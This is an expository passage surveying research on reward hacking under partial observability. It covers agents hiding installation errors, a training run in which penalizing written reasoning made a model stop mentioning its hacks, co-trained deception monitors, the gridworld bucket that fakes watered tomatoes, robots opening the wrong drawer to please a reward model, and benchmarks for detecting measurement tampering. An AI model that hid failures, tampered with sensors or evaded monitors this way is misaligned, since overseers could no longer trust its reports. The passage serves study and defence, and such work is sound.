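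In the version that Lang and colleagues tested, hiding errors carries an extra penalty, and a suspicious enough evaluator does stop the agent from hiding them. But the agent can still learn the wrong policy. When the installation succeeded one time in ten and the evaluator was 90% sure that silence meant a hidden failure, training produced an agent that attempted the installation with its errors visible, although it should not have attempted it at all.

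In another example, a successful installation is silent by default, but the agent can produce a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. The agent produces the log if the evaluator distrusts silence, and skips the installation if the evaluator trusts silence too much. Lang and colleagues calculated where the agent's behaviour should switch in both examples, then trained agents on the choices of a simulated evaluator. The results matched the calculations exactly for hidden errors, and in all but four cases for long logs.

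These environments are tiny and the evaluator is artificial, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. For evidence from practice, Lang and colleagues cite experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, who found deceptive behaviour in language models after training on limited feedback. Lang and colleagues' model also assumes that observations depend only on the state, so it leaves out an obvious way for an agent to mislead the evaluator, which is to tell it that the work went well.

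### Correcting for what the evaluator cannot see

If a designer knows how the evaluator forms beliefs, the learning algorithm can use that knowledge to look for a return function that explains the evaluator's choices. Lang and colleagues tested this in four settings of their two examples. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four, and the corrected method chose the right one in three. They attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback in that setting did not contain enough information to identify the right policy.

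If a change to the return function averages to zero under the evaluator's belief, whatever the evaluator observes, it doesn't affect the evaluator's choices, so no amount of feedback can reveal it. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity, counting only those that some reward on individual states could produce. If zero is the only such change, feedback determines the return function up to a constant.

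In the installation example, the set contains more than that. A successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the agent was discarding errors. Suppose the evaluator considers these two cases equally likely and values each at 3. The evaluator would make the same choices if success were worth 103 with errors discarded and −97 with errors visible, since the average is still 3. An algorithm that arrived at those numbers would train the agent to discard errors, even if its model of the evaluator were perfect. In the long-log example, the ambiguity disappears, so the correction can work reliably.

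When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes in the model of the evaluator's belief cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But somebody still has to write that model down, and this is hard because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that matter to the evaluator, combining partial evaluations, which take less effort, with a few complete ones, or finding ways to question the agent about what the evaluator missed. When some ambiguity remains, the correction can do harm, and they give a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than maximizing J_obs would.

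### When a helpful assistant withholds information

An agent may limit what a person sees even when its objective is good. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) study an assistant that has the same reward function as the person it helps, although only the person knows what that function is. An action interferes with observation if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information about the state.

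One reason for an assistant to interfere with what the user sees is to pass on private information. Suppose an assistant knows which software packages will run on a machine but can't tell the user directly. It could hide the documentation for those that won't run, so that the user sees less but learns which packages to install. This seems to contradict the classic result that free information never hurts a decision maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by distinguishing single actions from the assistant's whole policy. Single actions in an optimal solution may interfere, but there is always an optimal solution in which the policy as a whole does not. However, that solution may require the user to learn an unnatural code.

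An assistant may also withhold information to see what the person chooses without it, and so learn what they want. This incentive arises when the person considers only the immediate result of each decision. It disappears if the person acts optimally or can tell the assistant their preferences. An assistant may also have reason to withhold information from a person who makes more mistakes when they have all of it.

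In all these cases, a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs, so Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception". A user who knows that missing documentation means an incompatible package is not misled, but the evaluator in the installation example is, because it doesn't know this.

### A penalty on written reasoning

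Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an evaluator more to inspect. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46 for every 100 hacks at the start of training.

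An evaluator who judged by the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. A model can leave incriminating words out of its reasoning and keep the parts it needs to solve problems, so its need for the reasoning does not ensure that the reasoning stays informative. Google cites the penalized run as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

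### A monitor that reads the whole record

Li and colleagues try to catch what the evaluator misses by adding a second model as a monitor. They argue that the belief models in the 2024 work have to be specified by hand and do not carry over to open-ended tasks. They also argue that a capable agent can learn to get around a monitor that never changes, so they train theirs alongside the agent.

The agent first does its task and earns a reward from the evaluator's partial view. The monitor then reads the complete record and writes a critique, which either identifies a deception or reports that there is none. A fixed verifier, itself a language model, gives the monitor a score V:

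- +c if the critique correctly exposes a deception for which the record contains evidence
- 0 if it correctly reports that there was no deception
- −c if it is wrong, whether by inventing a deception or by missing one

The agent receives its original reward minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. This resembles the adversarial reward function that the 2016 paper proposed, but adds a check on the monitor's accusations. However, when the monitor is wrong, V is negative and the agent receives a bonus, so during training the agent can gain reward by confusing the monitor.

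Li and colleagues prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which the monitor plays its best response to every record and the agent plays its best response to the monitor. With a perfect verifier, the monitor exposes every deception and the agent avoids deceiving, provided that some truly optimal policy is honest and that the expected penalty for any deceptive policy exceeds what the policy gains from the evaluator's errors.

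In the installation example, suppose the monitor can prove concealment whenever a hidden installation fails, which is half the time. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 1.25 − λc/2, which looks worse than doing nothing once λc exceeds 3.5. The theorem requires λc to exceed 5.5, because the expected penalty, λc/2, must cover the whole shift of 2.75 in the evaluator's error.

The guarantee still holds with an imperfect verifier if the verifier's average score for every critique is off by less than c/2. When the agent has been honest, a correct critique should score 0 and a false accusation −c. Errors of c/2 on both scores could make them equal, and the monitor would then gain nothing by telling the truth. The penalty must also be large enough to allow for these errors. These conditions are demanding because they must hold for every possible record and critique. A verifier that is right on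 average across records but badly wrong about one kind does not meet them, and an agent in training may well find that kind.

The experiments used small models, Gemma3-4B-IT and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To reduce the verifier's errors, Li and colleagues added a test of whether the record supports each claim and fixed rules for accepting or rejecting claims. Compared with the strongest alternative methods, theirs did 26.0% better at reducing deception in a role-playing task. It raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% in answering questions with a search tool and by 39.8% in simulated online shopping.

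The gains persisted even when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. The 2016 paper predicted that a checking agent would need to be more powerful than the agent it checked, but this result suggests that access to the full record can make up for some lack of ability. The monitor can still only catch deception that leaves evidence in the record. If the record consists largely of the agent's own reasoning, a penalty may teach the agent to write less down, as happened at Google. It is harder for an agent to keep things out of logs kept by the surrounding software.

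## Automatic scoring from sensors, camera images and several measurements

A researcher needs a record of the outcome that does not come from the scorer to find out whether an agent's score is wrong. A simulator can supply one, because it tracks which drawer is open and which plant is dry regardless of what the agent's camera shows. Researchers who keep this record separate from the agent's score can measure the difference between the observed return and the true return.

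### The bucket and the tomatoes

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test worlds built at DeepMind, each a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent receives a reward, while a hidden "performance function" records how well it does what the designer wanted. In one world, the agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their cells. Each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step, so about half need water again within 23 steps. The agent earns reward for each tomato that looks watered. If it steps onto the cell with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered to it.

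Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to alter their observations instead of watering the tomatoes, so they earned high reward but scored badly on the hidden function. This was the kind of experiment called for in the 2016 paper, although the bucket is a delusion box that is easy to find and works perfectly.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that their own test may be unfair, because it expects an agent to know that the bucket is a trick and not an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. They answer that designers will misspecify rewards in practice and will want agents to follow the spirit of the objective. They also point out that an agent has a reason to overcome weaknesses that reduce its reward, but no reason to correct a faulty reward. Still, the agent needs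 some other source of information to tell the bucket from the sprinkler, because both produce the same observations and the same score.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these worlds into text and tested four language models on them without further training. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

| Model | Observed score | True score |
|---|---|---|
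| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

One model's two scores matched in every batch of episodes, so it probably never entered the bucket cell. That model also watered the most tomatoes.

Çağatan and Zhao describe the gaps as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. But their prompt gives the model only the grid, the agent's symbol, the four possible moves and a short history. It does not mention tomatoes, water or a bucket, and it does not report the reward. A model that wanders into the bucket cell fools the sensor in the narrow sense that it raises the observed score by changing what the scorer receives. But the model has no incentive to enter that cell, because nothing in the prompt indicates that there is a score. In 2017, by contrast, training on the reward taught the agents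 to use the bucket.

The size of the scores also counts against deliberate use of the bucket. A model that understood the bucket and was pursuing the reward would have walked in and stayed, scoring near the maximum. Çağatan and Zhao estimate the highest possible observed score at about 55, based on the 2017 results, when episodes could last 100 steps. Even if the shorter episodes halve that figure, GPT-5-mini earned only about half of what was available.

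Trajectories could settle the matter, but Çağatan and Zhao show none for the tomatoes. In another world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking's good score made it appear to accept being switched off, but its trajectories showed that it had mistaken the tile that interrupts the agent for an item to collect. A model could easily make the same mistake about a bucket. In a boat-racing world, telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its true score from −9.06 to 21.96, which suggests that it had failed partly because it did not know the task. Çağatan and Zhao did not repeat this test with the tomatoes.

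Their training experiments give better evidence about incentives, though they also leave out the tomato world. In one world, taking a shortcut carries a 30-point penalty. The observed reward includes this penalty only when a supervisor is present, while the true score always includes it. Before training, a model with 14 billion parameters had identical observed and true scores. After training on the observed reward, its observed score was about 40 and its true score about 25. Training had made the model better at the task but had also taught it to take the shortcut when no supervisor was present.

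### Opening the wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture of progress and error in robots scored from camera images. The robot is told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward comes from Robometer, a reward model that estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction. The simulator separately records how far each drawer has moved. An attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the robot fails to open the middle drawer far enough and pulls the upper one more than 20 millimetres further open.

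Before this training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of it on different rewards, with these changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's true record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

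They also ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on the true record. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the true record. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two trained policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so its direction is clearer than its size.

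This is exploited misreading, because the robot does not interfere with the camera. The frames show which drawer is open, but the reward model fails to use that information, unlike the case of the robot hand that only appeared to hold an object, where the flat picture was ambiguous. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the top drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. An instruction to pick up a cup brought all the scores close to zero. Robometer's scores therefore depend on the kind of task but hardly on which drawer the instruction names.

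A developer could easily miss the problem, because the success rate rises during training and Robometer looks accurate by the usual measure, the AUROC. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Robometer's AUROC on the untrained robot's attempts was 0.850.

That figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 352 were attempts that opened neither drawer far enough, and Robometer separated successes from these with an AUROC of 0.914. For the 72 wrong-drawer failures the figure was 0.539, close to guessing. Weighting the two by their numbers gives the reassuring total:

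(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 = 0.850

### Predicting which errors will grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of fine-tuning, in which training maximizes expected reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the initial policy. Multiplying the initial probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the best policy. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average for the attempts it can replace.

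On the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt. Robometer gave these failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts together. Wrong-drawer failures should therefore become more common, even though successes score slightly higher. Suppose β is 1 and every attempt receives the average score for its type, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Successes then rise from 17% to 23% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 18%, while the remaining failures fall from 69% to 58%.

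Under stronger optimization, the highest scores matter most, and success can fall. Luo and colleagues also ran a form of training that could only choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise to feed the policy. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it by making predictions before training. In their second task, a robot has to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial policy chooses a cube largely by its position, so a wrong stack mostly replaces a correct one, and the scores to compare are those of these two outcomes. When the decoy was nearly the same red, Robometer scored stacks from one of the two positions higher, whichever cube the robot had used. The rule predicted that errors would increase when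 the decoy was in the higher-scoring position, and they rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two arrangements it predicted no increase, and errors fell from 18% to zero.

The same comparison can check a reward model before training begins. It gave the right answer in all nine of their studies, seven of which were predicted in advance. The check takes between 120 and 512 attempts, while a single training run takes 5,040. But somebody has to label the outcomes of those attempts, and they need to have thought of "wrong drawer" as a category. The check would miss an error that nobody had thought to label separately, because it would be counted with the other failures.

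### Putting the other drawers back

Luo and colleagues propose a fix that removes the score a robot earns by moving the wrong object. After each attempt, they return every object not named in the instruction to its starting position in the simulator, render the eight frames again and give them to Robometer. An open upper drawer now appears as it was at the start, so the robot gets no credit for pulling it.

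On the drawer task, training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as training on the true record produced. In the stacking arrangement, errors that had grown to 69% fell to zero, and success rose from 19% to 82%. The policies transferred to the real arm, where they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

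A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved by more than a millimetre, failed on the drawers. The initial policy succeeded in 88 of 512 attempts, but it nudged another drawer in 85 of those successes. Training on this rule cut the number of successes to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs no labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore and edit the scene, so it cannot score attempts made in an ordinary room. It also leaves the robot and the named object where they were when the attempt ended. A robot hand between the camera and the object would still be there in the new frames, so the repair would not stop that trick.

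### Detecting tampering with several measurements

If one sensor is easy to fool, a designer can add more. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied cases where an AI system manipulates several measurements so that they all indicate a good outcome that has not occurred. Their simplest dataset consists of short Python programs. Each program puts a diamond into a vault, represented by a list, and then runs actions by a "protector" and a "robber". Three checks then test whether the shiniest object in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as a diamond, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

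When all three checks are positive, the program is a real positive if the diamond is still there and a fake positive if it is gone. In one fake positive, the protector adds a rock as hard as the diamond and rewrites the other two checks to give the expected answers, and then the robber takes the diamond.

The trusted programs use only simple actions, for which the checks are always right. The untrusted programs also use complicated actions, for which the checks may be wrong, and a detection method has no access to the truth about these. This imitates a situation where people understand an AI's simple plans but not its complicated ones.

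Roger and colleagues first train a language model to predict the results of the checks. To do this well, the model probably has to work out whether the diamond is in the vault, so its internal activity may contain the answer. As baselines, they train a classifier on the trusted programs alone, or use the model's confidence that all the checks will be positive. They compare these with five other methods:

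- Retraining only the model's final classifier on the trusted programs.
- Probing for evidence of tampering, which trains a classifier to recognise programs whose checks disagree, since a failed attempt at tampering may fool some checks and not others.
- Dirtiness probing, which learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, in the hope that fake positives look stranger than real ones.
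- Probing after concept erasure, which removes the information that all the checks are positive from the model's internal activity and then trains a classifier on the trusted data.
- Exclusion fine-tuning, which trains the overall prediction without the untrusted programs that have a negative check, so that the model is less likely to base this prediction on signs of tampering.

They measure how often each method ranks a real positive above a fake one. Classifiers trained with the true answers set the ceiling.

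| Dataset | Results in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Four methods beat both baselines. |
| Stories about an AI that has to meet a profit target and may deceive the auditors | Probing for evidence of tampering did best. Dirtiness probing and concept erasure did somewhat worse, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. |
| Texts rewritten under a list of conditions | Probing for evidence of tampering and dirtiness probing beat the baselines but fell short of the ceiling. |
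| Python functions checked by test cases | No method did better than the baselines. |

The paper gives conflicting accounts of how close the best methods came to the ceiling on the first two datasets. According to its discussion, they almost reached it, but its detailed results show them well short on the stories and are inconsistent for the diamonds. On the stories, some classifiers trained on trusted data did worse than guessing, because a feature that marked good outcomes in simple stories was more common in the fake positives.

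Failed tampering leaves useful evidence in the first two datasets but not in the last two. A function that passes three tests and fails two usually just has a bug, so disagreement among its tests is weak evidence of tampering. Probing for evidence of tampering relies on disagreement being a sign of attempted tampering.

The language models had only 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the datasets were fixed, so no agent was learning to evade the detectors. Prasad and colleagues used probes as rewards in 2026, which does give an agent an incentive to evade them, but those probes had learned from labels from a model with web search. In the diamond problem, by assumption, nobody can supply such labels for the hard cases.

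### When another camera or check helps

Roger and colleagues illustrate why disagreement between sensors is useful with the example of two cameras watching a diamond. If an intruder hacks only one camera, its footage contradicts the other's. If an attempt fools each camera one time in ten, independently of the others, it fools two cameras one time in a hundred and three one time in a thousand.

These figures assume the agent must fool each camera separately. If a single action fools them all one time in ten, the agent can succeed at least that often, however many cameras there are. Some of the diamond programs contain actions like this, such as replacing the vault with an imitation or changing Python's print function, which all three results pass through. The bucket likewise works on every tomato at once. Such an action may also leave no disagreement between the measurements for a detector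 to find.

Extra cameras can still help when something blocks a view by accident. In *RMTL*, Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026) scored a simulated robot arm from six angles and averaged the results, because the gripper often hid the cube from some of the cameras. In the two episodes they show, the average was smoother than the score from a single camera. But when the reward compared the images with one description of the finished task, training failed with either one camera or six. It succeeded after they divided the task into three stages, each with its own description. They did not test an agent that learns to block its cameras.

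Averaging also rewards the agent for fooling one camera, by up to a sixth of the full range if there are six cameras. Taking the lowest score would remove that reward unless the agent fooled all six, but it would also lower the score for good work if the gripper accidentally hid the cube from one camera.

More cameras would probably not have solved the drawer problem, since each would have shown the wrong drawer to the same reward model. Adding the second reward model, RoboReward-8B, would not have solved it either. It gave wrong-drawer failures and successes the same average score, 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. Averaging its scores with Robometer's gives 0.78 for wrong-drawer failures and about 0.56 for all attempts, so by the rule of Luo and colleagues these failures would still become more common.

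Adding a scorer with different weaknesses helped. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on simulator labels for 384 attempts and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. With another initial policy, training on the product raised success by 15.5 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged, while training on Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. The classifier alone worked just as well as the product. It gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.05, below its average of 0.12 for all attempts, whereas both reward models had scored them well above average.
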